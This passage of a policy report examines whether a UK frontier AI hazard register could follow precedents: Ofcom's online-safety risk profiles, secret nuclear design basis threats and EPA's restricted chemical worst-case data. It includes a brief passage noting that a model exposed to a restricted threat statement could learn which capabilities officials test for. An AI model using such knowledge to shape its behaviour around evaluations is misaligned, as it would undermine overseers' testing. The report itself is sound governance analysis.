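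In November 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation that depends much more directly on risk assessment. According to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether a large platform launched a feature that makes content disappear after viewing without first properly assessing its risks. Ofcom has made no finding yet. The duty to assess a significant change before making it resembles the pre-release testing that AI developers now do voluntarily, except that a platform can be fined for skipping the assessment.

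There is little sign yet that children see less harmful content. Quinn reports that about seven in ten 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom in late 2025 that they had seen some, about the same share as in the spring before the children's duties began. Personalised feeds were the most common route, at 35% compared with 37% earlier. TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children and, according to Ofcom, offered no significant changes. In November 2026, Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) reported that children's exposure had not changed significantly over the duties' first nine months.

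These surveys cover legal but harmful content, not crimes such as grooming, and nine months is a short time. But they suggest that a company can read a regulator's analysis, disagree with it and carry on until forced to change. Ofcom published its evidence about recommender systems in 2024 and was still arguing with the companies about their feeds in 2026.

### Length, cost and ageing evidence

The illegal content register is more than 470 pages long, which is more than most small firms will read, so Ofcom wrote the profiles, which are less nuanced. Airbnb and Booking.com wanted different profiles for different types of service, because a feature that is dangerous on one may be harmless on another. Ofcom answered that its evidence was too uneven to support separate profiles, and that anyone who needed more detail could consult the register.

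Reddit objected to the paperwork that compliance required, and the Scottish Government worried about charities and community groups with no risk specialists. The campaign group CARE thought Ofcom should choose whichever format minimised harm, whatever the burden on companies. Ofcom replied that the Act obliges it to consider the burden, and that firms are more likely to produce a good assessment if the profile is easy to use. That seems right for the smallest services, but the weak records in the 2025 review came mostly from companies that could have afforded to do better.

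A published list also lets a provider paste Ofcom's risk factors into its own document, add a risk level and look compliant. Ofcom found records that named the right factors but hardly used them, which is consistent with copying but does not prove it. As a remedy, Ofcom asks for evidence that each protection works, which a firm cannot copy from a public document.

Some of the evidence was already old when firms first had to use it. Ofcom's examples of chatbots giving dangerous instructions came from a news article of December 2022 and OpenAI's 2023 report on early versions of GPT-4. By March 2025, when the first assessments were due, companies had released several newer generations of models. The children's charity 5Rights had warned during the consultation that the profiles would have difficulty keeping up with generative AI unless Ofcom updated them regularly.

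Firms disagreed about how often Ofcom should make revisions. Lloyds Banking Group, which watches for new kinds of fraud, wanted a review every six months. The review site Trustpilot wanted one set of changes a year, and the trade body techUK asked for no significant changes to the children's profiles within a year of publication. The Act says only that Ofcom must make revisions "from time to time", and in 2024 Ofcom had not decided on a schedule.

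Ofcom took about eight months to update the register for two harms that it already covered. In December 2025 the government made cyberflashing (sending unwanted sexual images) and encouraging serious self-harm priority offences, which carry stricter duties. Ofcom consulted on changes to the register in March and April 2026, and Mondaq's *Ofcom Adds Two New Priority Offences Under The Online Safety Act* reported the finished version in August. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would more than triple in eight months.

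The register's legal force makes the delay harder to avoid. Platforms must update their assessments whenever Ofcom makes a significant change, which creates work for thousands of companies and gives Ofcom good reason to consult first. AISI can correct a figure in a blog post without consulting first because no company has a legal duty that depends on it.

### How far the comparison applies to frontier AI

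Starting from features would suit AI developers well. A government could ask a developer whether anyone can download the model, whether customers can retrain it, and whether it can run code without a person's approval, then link each feature to the hazards it makes more likely. Attackers would learn very little from such a list, because developers advertise most of these features. The developer would learn which of its design choices worry the government, information that the National Risk Register does not provide.

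Ofcom's openness would be harder to copy in a register of frontier AI hazards. Its evidence comes largely from police, charities, researchers and victims, and describes what offenders already do. Publishing the fact that groomers use private messages gives them almost no help. Some AI hazards have no history of misuse. If testers discover that a model can help with a step in making a biological weapon, a detailed entry could be how people outside the laboratory first learn that the method works.

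Ofcom's standard of evidence causes a second difficulty. In the profile for user-to-user services, Ofcom lists a harm against a feature only where strong evidence links them. This keeps the profile credible and, in practice, safe to publish, because well-documented crimes are seldom secret. Applied to frontier AI, the same rule would admit deepfake fraud and AI-assisted hacking but could exclude new biological threats and, like the evidence test for the National Security Risk Assessment, loss of control. The government could then publish almost all of its AI register, but the register would omit some of the hazards that worry it most.

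Ofcom had too little evidence to tie particular features of search engines to particular crimes, so its profile for search engines described the general risk and left out the list of harms. An AI entry could likewise warn that a class of model may provide serious help with biological weapons, and leave the test results to a closed version. Developers would then know they had something to assess, but they would need the closed version to know what level of capability should worry them.

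Ofcom could not have briefed 100,000 services in private, but a few officials could brief every major frontier developer in an afternoon. The argument that publication reaches firms officials would have overlooked is therefore weaker for developers than for platforms. It remains strong for banks, hospitals and water companies, although the Online Safety Act does not require them to read Ofcom's register. Ofcom writes the register for the companies whose services carry the harm, so a bank that wants to know about fraud on social media has to work out the lessons for itself.

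Some AI companies may soon have to use Ofcom's register. Griffiths notes that the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers bring more generative AI services within the online safety rules. Those companies would then have to assess whether their products help people commit the listed offences. But the Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm to individuals, so the register would not cover an AI agent that broke into a company's network and damaged only its systems.

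## The secret threat statement for nuclear sites

Platforms regulated by Ofcom must take account of a public risk analysis, but operators of nuclear sites must prepare for an attack that officials describe in a document the public cannot read in full. Regulators call this document a design basis threat because operators design their security around it. The United States publishes an outline and restricts the details. Britain classifies the statement but publishes the standards inspectors use to judge a site's defences.

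### A public outline with restricted numbers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American civil reactors. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* defines a design basis threat as a general description of the attackers a site must be able to defend against "with high assurance". It isn't meant to describe the worst attack imaginable. Guards must stop attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment, but they do not strictly have to defeat them. A duty to defeat them might have pushed private guards into offensive tactics that the law forbids, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

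The public outline is section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*. The table compares its text with the details that only licensees and officials see.

| Feature | Public rule | Restricted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Well trained, willing to kill or be killed, in one group or several | How many there are |
| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy | Which weapons and ammunition |
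| Equipment | Explosives and incapacitating agents carried by hand | How much weight each attacker carries |
| Vehicle bombs | On land or water, possibly combined with an assault | How large the bomb is |

The rule also covers an insider who passes on information or joins the attack. It gives much less detail about computer threats, listing only "a cyber attack".

The NRC puts the details in "adversary characteristics documents" and shows them only to cleared people who need them. Some of the material is classified. The rest is Safeguards Information, an American category for sensitive but unclassified security details, so it resembles a restricted version of a hazard register. Anyone who acquires it must follow the rules for protecting it, whether or not they hold a licence.

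The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that set out the current rule, explains that the public text is legally binding on licensees and the restricted documents are guidance on how to comply with it. The NRC can revise the guidance without changing the rule, as long as the revision stays within the scope of the public text. It can therefore respond to new intelligence without the public consultation that slows Ofcom's updates.

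The drawback of vaguer public wording is that officials can change more in private. In 2007 the NRC deleted the phrases "several persons" and "small group", which it considered too subjective to be useful. It also changed "up to and including" to "including" in the passage on weapons, to give itself more flexibility. The old wording had implied a limit that critics could cite.

### Changing the statement without public comment

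The NRC issued its first design basis threat in 1977, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Ninth Circuit, 2009). The statement covered attackers with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued orders to its licensees and kept the details secret. An order of 29 April 2003 replaced the threat statement. It increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and raised the maximum size of a vehicle bomb. Sites had to submit new security plans within a year and carry them out by 29 October 2004. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, estimated that security improvements since the attacks had cost more than $1.2 billion by June 2004.

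Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, sued. According to Public Citizen, they argued that the NRC had unlawfully revised the rule without following the proper procedures, which normally include public notice and a chance to comment. The NRC then agreed to hold a rulemaking, which made the case moot, so the court did not decide whether an agency can change a public rule through secret orders.

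In August 2005 Congress also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a rule and to consider 12 factors, including attacks from the air. The NRC (2005) published a proposal on 7 November to turn the 2003 requirements into a general rule. The final rule took effect on 18 April 2007, almost four years after the 2003 order.

The NRC received 919 comments on the rule. One asked for a thorough assessment of the danger of cyber attacks, and the NRC added cyber attack to the final rule, citing public comment as one of its reasons. About 820 comments called for shields of steel beams and cables, or something similar, to protect reactors from aircraft, but the NRC refused.

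Some commenters wanted sites to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC could not disclose its own number, but it explained that it had analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks to reach it. It also noted that an official terrorism report had counted the hijackings as four separate attacks. Critics could therefore dispute the method but could not tell whether the number was too low.

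The two groups, joined by the state of New York, then challenged the final rule. They mainly complained that the NRC had left out attacks from the air. They also argued that it had improperly relied on information the public could not see.

On 24 July 2009 the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge. All three judges accepted the secrecy. Judge Hall's majority opinion held that the Atomic Energy Act, which governs the NRC, specifically allows the agency to withhold Safeguards Information, and that the NRC may act on information in its own files. The majority also accepted that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to fight off an airliner, because only the military has the weapons to do so. In its view, the NRC could rely on other federal agencies to prevent such an attack and on the plants' own measures to limit the damage.

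Judge Thomas dissented on the aircraft issue. The NRC had cited its own engineering studies, which found it unlikely that an aircraft would both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Every other study in the record suggested that some plants might not withstand the impact. The NRC had not shown its studies to the judges in private, even with passages removed, so the court had to "accept on faith" that they supported the NRC's conclusion.

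His objection could easily have been met without publishing the study. Courts can examine sensitive documents in private, and letting three judges read this one would have been very unlikely to help a terrorist. A law can authorise keeping a document secret, but someone independent still has to check that its contents support the decision.

### The 2006 review and the regulator's reply

GAO looked at how the NRC revised the threat statement in 2003. Its investigators read the restricted papers and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had made the decision. They produced a classified report and a public version, which came out in April 2006.

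Reviewers found the process for writing the threat statement generally logical. Specialist staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied terrorist attacks around the world, then asked which of the attackers' methods could plausibly be used against an American nuclear plant. In January 2003 they sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The industry's objections arrived while the staff were still analysing the intelligence, and the staff changed several recommendations before submitting them to the commissioners in April.

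| Disputed item | Industry's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was unlikely, and some sites lacked the land to keep one far enough away | Staff cut it to the size the industry had proposed, and commissioners agreed |
| Weapons | One would make existing shields obsolete, and another would cost $1–7 million a site at first | Staff dropped several, and commissioners dropped two more |
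| Violent insider | Equipment would cost $2–8 million a site, plus $5 million a year for extra staff | The threat stayed, but a staff screening programme could count towards reducing it |

The most troubling case is the commissioners' removal of two weapons. The staff had reported that one had been found in weapons caches in the United States and that the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for the removal in the memorandum recording their decision. In his written vote, one commissioner classed the weapons as those of an "enemy of the United States". Under a 1967 rule, made with a possible Cuban attack in mind, plants do not have to defend against such enemies. Another commissioner wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to face the weapons.

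GAO concluded that the process "created the appearance" of changes based on what the industry thought feasible, and raised the possibility of inappropriate influence. It did not find that the industry had dictated the result. NRC staff had kept the insider threat and one weapon despite the industry's objections, and officials at other agencies had no intelligence that contradicted the NRC's number of attackers. But the staff had also made changes the industry wanted when the intelligence had not changed. GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's views, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to handle.

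Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, replied by letter on 23 February 2006. He wrote that the NRC had deliberately consulted the industry during the analysis to improve security quickly after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to finishing its proposals before consulting the industry. He rejected any suggestion that the decisions were arbitrary and argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement. He added that the commissioners' voting record already explained their reasons. GAO had read that record and found that individual commissioners had used different criteria. Reyes neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations.

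Danielle Brian, who ran the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, went further than the investigators had. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, she called the findings "shocking" and said they detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". That overstates the report, which described only the appearance and possibility of such influence.

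Secrecy probably made the problem worse. The industry saw the draft and commented on it in detail, but GAO could not discuss the details with Brian's group because they were Safeguards Information. Firms that must pay for the defences will naturally argue that the statement should describe a smaller threat. In an open consultation, people who live near the plants can argue for a larger one, but in this consultation only state governments could speak for them. A restricted register of AI hazards would have the same weakness if developers were the only outsiders to see a draft.

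### Britain's planning assumptions and public principles

The British government sets out the capabilities it assumes attackers have in a classified document, long known as the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions. There appears to be no public summary as detailed as the American rule. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require an operator to have a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Inspectors therefore have to know the assumptions as well as the operator does.

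ONR publishes the standards it uses to judge a site's security plan. Its *Security Assessment Principles*, first issued in 2017, cover leadership, staff competence, suppliers, physical protection, cyber security, the trustworthiness of the workforce, guarding and emergency response. They replaced more prescriptive guidance and mostly describe what a site's security should achieve, leaving the operator to work out how. The public cannot read the plan itself or the description of the attack it must withstand.

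An American reader can therefore argue about the kind of attack plants prepare for, as the campaigners did over aircraft. A British reader can argue about the quality of management that ONR expects, but has little basis for disputing the threat. Britain's approach gives attackers less information, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that officials have left something out.

The law supports the secrecy. ONR vets people who work in sensitive roles, and the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it an offence to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site, if the person intends that harm or is reckless about it. The state also provides some of the protection itself through the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialist armed police force that guards many of the sites.

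### Whether it could work for frontier developers

Both countries can enforce the statement while keeping it secret because few firms need it, officials can vet its readers, sites can store it securely, and inspectors who have read it check whether sites comply. Frontier developers meet these conditions unevenly.

The companies building the most capable AI models are few enough to receive a secret threat statement. In 2006 the United States had 103 commercial reactors at 65 sites, and there are fewer of these companies than that. But every reactor needs a licence, so the NRC always knows who should receive the statement. A company can train a model without asking anyone, and officials may not know that it needs the document until the model exists. AISI found open-weight models only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a restricted statement would reach the leading developers but miss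 many of the people who could soon do the same harm, as well as nearly all the banks, hospitals and water companies that need to defend themselves.

Vetting developers' staff is harder. The think tank RAND reviewed seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, for lessons about protecting AI companies from theft and misuse. Its report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), suggests giving developers more access to government vetting programmes. This would help with American staff, but developers recruit internationally, and British vetting normally requires several years' residence in the country. Washington's brief ban on foreign nationals using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how a rule based on nationality can exclude some of a company's own staff. A developer might have to hide a dangerous-capability threshold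 from some of the researchers who test for it. Officials could avoid some of these problems by marking the document OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, but it would then have weaker protection against foreign intelligence services.

Foreign ownership matters less than the location of the work. The Ninth Circuit notes that Congress was concerned about foreign control of reactor operators when it wrote the Atomic Energy Act. Britain is more permissive, and EDF, which the French state owns, runs the country's operating nuclear power stations. This works because the reactors, guards and documents are all in Britain, where ONR's inspectors can enter the sites. Most leading AI developers do much of their work abroad. A British official could give a secret requirement to an American company's London office, but the people who would have to follow it might be in California. The American government could also object,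 as it did over British testing in September.

A power station can keep its threat statement in a safe and build barriers against the threats it describes. An AI developer would have to turn a similar statement into tests and training decisions, which would spread its contents through the company's ordinary computer systems, where AI agents also work. If the text reached an agent, or the data used to train the next model, a model could learn which abilities officials were looking for. Officials could avoid this by running the tests themselves and telling the developer only the result, but then the developer would be acting on a result it could not check.

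The lack of an inspector is the most serious gap, because giving a firm the right document does not ensure that it is ready. American plants had all received the 2003 statement, yet the NRC still found failures when it staged mock attacks. In one exercise the attackers destroyed three of their four targets before guards could stop them. The NRC had tested only 20 of the 65 sites by November 2005, and GAO thought it too early to conclude that every site could defend itself.

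AISI could do this job for AI if it had the legal powers it now lacks. The strictest option Mitch and colleagues describe would create such an inspector in the United States. Congress would legally require high-risk developers to meet security standards, and officials would check compliance through visits and simulated break-ins. The researchers expect this option to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden on industry. Their two voluntary certification schemes would be cheaper, but a company that disliked the requirements could stay out.

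Speed would also be a problem for an AI register. American plants had 18 months to put the 2003 statement into practice. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time. The power to update restricted guidance without a new rule, which the NRC has, would help only if developers could change their safeguards as fast as officials changed the guidance.

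An inspector alone would not be enough, because in 2003 the weakness was in the threat statement as well as in the plants. The public learned of it because GAO's investigators could read the secret papers and were independent of both the NRC and the industry. They removed the Safeguards Information and published what they described as substantially the same report. A British register with a restricted version for developers would need a reviewer with similar access to compare officials' first draft with the version written after developers commented.

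## Worst-case accident data for American chemical plants

In the late 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, was about to publish online how far a gas cloud could spread from each American chemical plant and how many people lived within that distance. These figures could also have interested an attacker. Law enforcement agencies objected, and Congress halted the release and ordered the government to assess both the danger of publishing the figures and the accidents that publication might prevent.

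### What the plants had to file

In 1984 a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people. Congress responded two years later by requiring American companies to report the hazardous chemicals they held and released. In 1990 it amended the Clean Air Act to make the most dangerous plants plan against accidents. Under EPA's 1996 rule, any plant that holds more than a set amount of a listed toxic or flammable substance must file a risk management plan. About 15,000 plants, including many farm suppliers and waterworks, filed the first plans.

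Each plan describes the plant's accident record and safety measures, and includes an off-site consequence analysis, which estimates the harm an accident could do outside the plant. According to EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000), the operator of a plant with a toxic gas must assume that its largest vessel empties within ten minutes in nearly still air. The operator calculates how far the gas would travel before thinning to a set concentration, draws a circle of that radius and counts the residents inside. The plan gives no likelihood for this scenario, which can be more extreme than the reasonable worst-case scenarios used by British planners, because those exclude highly unlikely events.

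A neighbour or an attacker could mistake the population figure for a death toll. A release would kill fewer people, because a real cloud drifts downwind in a narrow plume and would reach only a small part of the circle, and many people near the edge would survive it.

EPA decided against prescribing many specific safety measures, expecting neighbours, journalists and local officials to read the scenarios and press companies to make their plants safer. For many plants already covered by older safety rules, the analysis and the public plan were perhaps the only significant new requirements. Withholding the scenarios would therefore remove much of what made the regulation work.

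### The security objection and the 1999 Act

EPA designed the form so that answers would go straight into an electronic database. Nearly all members of its advisory subcommittee, which included industry and public interest groups, recommended putting the plans online. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a target. They worried more about a searchable collection of every plant's figures than about the figures for any single plant.

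EPA responded by posting the plans without the consequence analysis. But anyone could still have requested the missing sections in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them. Congress prevented this with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which President Clinton signed on 5 August. The act exempted the data from information requests for a year and gave the president that year to assess the risks and benefits and write permanent rules. The president assigned the Department of Justice to assess the added risk of attack and EPA to assess the safety benefit.

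In the meantime, officials who wilfully disclosed the restricted sections faced fines of up to $1 million a year, though not prison. Congress also forbade them to publish any state or national ranking of plants drawn from the data. With a ranking, attackers would not have had to search for targets themselves, which is the danger Bostrom describes. Most plants had to hold a public meeting to explain their plans, although small businesses could post a summary instead.

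Local officials reacted more cautiously than Congress had intended. The law still allowed them to discuss the data with residents, but several told EPA that they would not request it for fear of releasing it by accident. EPA knew of no official who had passed any of it on. During the transition year, the public could also request the data with the plants' names and locations removed, but nobody did, presumably because residents wanted to know about the plant near them.

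### How the Justice Department judged the risk of attack

In an April assessment, the Department of Justice (2000) reviewed trends in terrorism and past incidents. Releases during the war in Bosnia showed that attackers could use explosives to cause a large chemical release. Two plots in the United States, both stopped by the police, showed that criminals there had considered doing so. The department concluded that terrorists were increasingly interested in weapons of mass destruction and that a chemical plant could serve as one.

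The department then asked which parts of the analysis would help an attacker choose a target or increase the casualties. The most useful were how far the release would travel, how many people lived within that distance, and which schools, parks and other places it might reach. Nobody had collected these facts for the whole country in a form as easy to search as EPA's database, so the department found that posting them would raise the risk, though it didn't estimate by how much. No attacker had yet succeeded in causing such a release in the United States.

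The Department of Justice and EPA responded to critics of this reasoning in their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). One critic pointed out that a terrorist could also use baseball schedules and stadium capacities to estimate how many people he might kill. The agencies replied that a stadium, unlike a chemical plant, is not itself a potential weapon. Others argued that an attacker could work out similar figures from public sources. The agencies accepted this but said it would take considerable effort and know-how.

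EPA's own assessment weakens that reply. It found that ordinary people would not do the calculation but that determined people or organisations could do it "relatively easily". A terrorist group is much more like a determined organisation than an ordinary person, so the need to do the calculation would mainly have stopped ordinary people. The better security argument was that a website would have let criminals, who usually avoid showing their faces while planning a crime, get the data anonymously.

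### How EPA judged the safety benefit

EPA could not measure the effect of data that the public had not yet seen, so it relied mainly on a comparison with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that companies release each year. Reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988, although industrial output had grown. Beierle notes in a paper for the research institute Resources for the Future that Congress created the inventory to improve understanding of risks, so the fall in emissions surprised many people.

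Publicity may have caused some of the fall. Seven companies that the press repeatedly named among the worst polluters cut their emissions by between 65% and 95%. But companies with very high emissions may also be able to cut them most cheaply. EPA therefore compared nine plants that the press had named as the worst in their states with similar nearby plants that had not been criticized. Only the named plants cut their emissions. This comparison is better evidence, but EPA described it as informal, and it provides no direct evidence about accidents.

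In the four states EPA examined, reported spills of hazardous substances from fixed sites had fallen 60% from their 1992 peak, while spills of oil and spills during transport, which attracted less public scrutiny, showed no clear trend. Measuring from the peak year makes the fall look larger. Federal workplace regulators also issued a new safety standard for dangerous chemical processes in 1992, so publicity was not the only change. In the industries with the most serious accidents, the number of serious accidents stayed fairly constant from 1994 to 1998.

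Two smaller pieces of evidence were more direct. In Delaware and Nevada, some plants that already complied with similar state rules changed chemicals or cut their stocks to avoid filing a federal plan that the public could read. In late 1999 the *Washington Post* reported on chlorine and safety problems at Blue Plains, a sewage works in Washington, using scenario details from the summary of the works' plan. The scenario had no effect until a reporter found and explained it. The mayor and the water authority then immediately promised to fix the problems, and the authority moved up its replacement of the chlorine by a year and a half.

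EPA also found that people rarely make an effort to get hazard data. Local committees received about 3,500 requests a year for paper records on chemical stocks, while one website with inventory data recorded 240,000 searches. A California agency held seven meetings about its plans and sent 500 to 1,000 invitations for each, but an average of two to five people came.

### Why nobody could compare the two

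The first plans recorded 1,913 accidents over about five years, with 33 deaths, all on site, and some 8,300 injuries. EPA estimated that these accidents cost an average of $650 million a year. About 94% of this was property damage and lost production, which companies already had good reason to prevent. Data from five ordinary years are also a poor basis for estimating the chance of another disaster like Bhopal.

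The agencies said they did not have enough data to estimate how many lives publication might save or cost. A simple formula shows what they would have needed to know:

break-even rise in the yearly chance of an attack = (yearly cost of accidents × share prevented) ÷ cost of one attack

Suppose publication prevented 10% of the cost of accidents, or $65 million a year, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. EPA valued a life at $5.4 million, so the deaths alone would cost $5.4 billion. Publication would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an attack by more than about 1.2 percentage points a year. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, the threshold falls to 0.12 points. The 10% and the death tolls are invented, and neither assessment contains the data needed for better figures.

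The agencies instead argued that an attack would probably do much more harm than an accident, and that the added danger would begin at once while the safety benefit would take time. Delay alone is a poor reason to give up safety improvements, because ones that take three years to begin can prevent accidents for decades afterwards. The agencies' stronger argument was that they could never recall the database once others had copied it.

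### The compromise of August 2000

The rule took effect on 4 August 2000, a day before the deadline. Officials divided the fields of the consequence analysis by how useful each would be to an attacker.

| Field | Where the public could see it |
|---|---|
| Distance, residents affected, nearby places and map | On paper in reading rooms |
| Name of the chemical released | On paper in reading rooms |
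| Other details of the release, such as its duration | Online only where the value was fixed and widely known |
| Safety measures that would limit the release | Online |

The government promised at least 50 federal reading rooms across the country. Visitors had to show identification, sign in and certify that they had looked up no more than ten plants that month. They could read the paper copies and take notes by hand but could not photocopy them. The rooms kept the sign-in sheets for three years in case the police needed them. Officials decided against a national database of visitors, so the monthly limit depended on visitors telling the truth under threat of prosecution.

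Of the counties that had any of these plants, 82% had ten or fewer, so most residents could read about all of them in one visit. Harris County, Texas, had 201, which would have taken 21 months to read about. The final rule therefore also required the rooms to show visitors the plans for any plant that could affect the area where they lived or worked. Local committees could choose to show the same plans without checking identification.

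The limit was much more restrictive for anyone comparing plants across the country. EPA had argued that people understand a hazard best by comparing it with others of its kind. Comparing a local ammonia store with the 7,506 other ammonia scenarios would have taken more than 60 years.

The agencies also planned an online look-up where anyone could enter an address and learn whether a release from at least one plant might reach it. The result would omit the plant's name and distance but include where to find them. Worried residents would then have a reason to visit a reading room, while the look-up itself would be of almost no use to an attacker.

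The restrictions had gaps. Plants could publish their own analysis, and about 1,000 had done so. Most of the summaries already online contained at least some of the restricted figures. The section of each plan that stayed online listed the plant's regulated chemicals, so if a plant had only one, readers could identify the chemical whose name was withheld. Other critics thought the rule too lax, and Logomasini warned in a newspaper article, *Internet, EPA and Terrorism?*, that it might well ensure the data reached the internet.

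### From the reading rooms to the 2026 proposal

There seems to be no public evidence that any attacker used the filed data. That is only weak evidence that publishing all of it would have been safe, because the government never put the complete set online. EPA took even the unrestricted sections off its website after the September 2001 attacks.

Accident figures are also hard to interpret. *Health and Safety Protections Against Chemical Emergencies Eliminated and Weakened*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, counts 113 deaths since 2004 and more than 20,000 people injured or needing treatment. If those totals run to 2026, they average about 5 deaths and 900 injuries a year, compared with about 7 and 1,700 in the late 1990s. But the totals may stop earlier, and the programme now covers fewer than 12,000 plants. The worst-case figures were kept in reading rooms for the whole period,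 so online publication cannot explain any improvement.

The rules on disclosure have changed with each recent administration. According to EPA, a 2017 rule required more public information, but most of the rule never took effect, and a 2019 rule withdrew or altered parts of it. A 2024 rule restored many of its requirements. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) recounts that on 1 March 2024 EPA introduced an online tool that let people look up regulated plants and see the names of their chemicals and their accident records. Descriptions of the tool do not mention the worst-case scenarios, and in January 2025 EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* still directed the public to the reading rooms for the plans themselves.

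On 12 March 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. Its new administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the previous administration had ignored national security experts and made chemical plants more vulnerable to attack. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the security argument overblown in Grist's *EPA Poised to Roll Back Rule*. Industry groups had asked EPA to shut down the tool, which covered nearly 12,000 plants. EPA took it offline late on Friday 18 April, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). The agency does not appear to have published a new assessment of the risk, of the kind Congress required in 1999.

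Removing the tool did not keep the information offline. By September 2025 the coalition had posted a map on its own website showing the regulated plants and their proximity to schools and hospitals, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. In 2000 the Justice Department considered information about nearby buildings especially useful to an attacker, so the coalition's map may be more sensitive than EPA's tool. EPA also can't correct errors in the map.

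On 24 February 2026, the EPA proposed changing many parts of its 2024 rule, including the provisions on public information (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The lawyers Mills and Brogdon expect the changes to require companies to share less information with the public (*EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, 2026). The changes were still only proposed in August 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

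### What carries over to AI hazards

The American officials sorted fields by what an attacker could do with them. British officials could do the same for an AI register, but they should not expect the same result. Safety measures could go online in 2000 because the form recorded only their general type, such as a shut-off valve, and not their location. A note that a particular safeguard on an AI model fails against a particular technique would be much more useful to an attacker. Impact estimates, which most worried the Justice Department, may be among the safest fields to publish in an AI register, because a high impact score for an AI-assisted attack on hospitals does not identify any one hospital.

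Officials would also need to read the public fields together, as an attacker would. At a plant that listed only one chemical, the withheld name was easy to infer. An AI entry that left out a model's name but gave its release date and test score could likewise reveal which model it was.

The limits on access depended on it being slow to visit a reading room and copy figures by hand. AI tools would save some of that time, since they could turn photos of handwritten notes into a database or rebuild a withheld estimate from public inputs.

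The address look-up would be easier to adapt to an AI register. A water company could enter the kinds of control system it uses on a government website and learn whether any entry in the register concerned those systems, without seeing the entry. If one did, the company could prove its identity and ask for more information. The website would also reach firms that officials had not thought to brief. Attackers could run the same search, so the categories would have to be broad enough that a match revealed little.

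British officials could produce better estimates than the Americans had in 2000. Neither American agency reported testing whether people with the database chose more dangerous targets than people without it. AISI could measure the uplift from a draft AI entry by giving it to one group of testers and withholding it from another. To estimate the benefit, officials could brief some firms before others and check whether those firms repaired their systems sooner. They would still have to guess how many people intend an attack, and the chemical case shows how much the estimated risk can depend on that guess.

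## One frontier AI entry divided between public and closed versions

The officials who divided the chemical plants' worst-case data judged each field by how much it would help an attacker. Officials dividing an AI register would also need to estimate how much each field would help defenders. A hypothetical entry might describe, only in general terms, a person using a frontier AI model to plan a biological attack, with no organism, method or target named. It would be among the hardest entries to publish, because the harm could be enormous and most readers could do little to prevent it.

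### A test for each field

Suppose officials are deciding whether to publish one field of the entry. If they withhold it, the chance of an attack over the next two years is p, and an attack would do an amount of harm L. If they publish it, defenders read it and act, which lowers the chance by d. But there is also a probability q that a hostile reader learns something new from the field, and in that case the chance of an attack rises by u. The expected harm is:

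withheld: p × L

published: (p − d + q × u) × L

Publication therefore reduces the expected harm when:

d > q × u

L drops out because an attack that defenders prevent would do the same damage as one that a hostile reader carries out, so officials can decide without knowing how many people would die. The American agencies could not do this with the chemical data, because publication might have prevented accidents while encouraging attacks, and accidents and attacks do very different amounts of damage.

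These numbers are invented. Suppose that publishing a general description of the danger would lead developers and laboratory suppliers to take steps that cut the chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points. Most hostile readers already know that AI might help them, so q is 0.1. The description is vague, so u is 0.5 points. Publishing therefore adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points to the chance of an attack, less than the 0.2 points it removes, so officials should publish the description.

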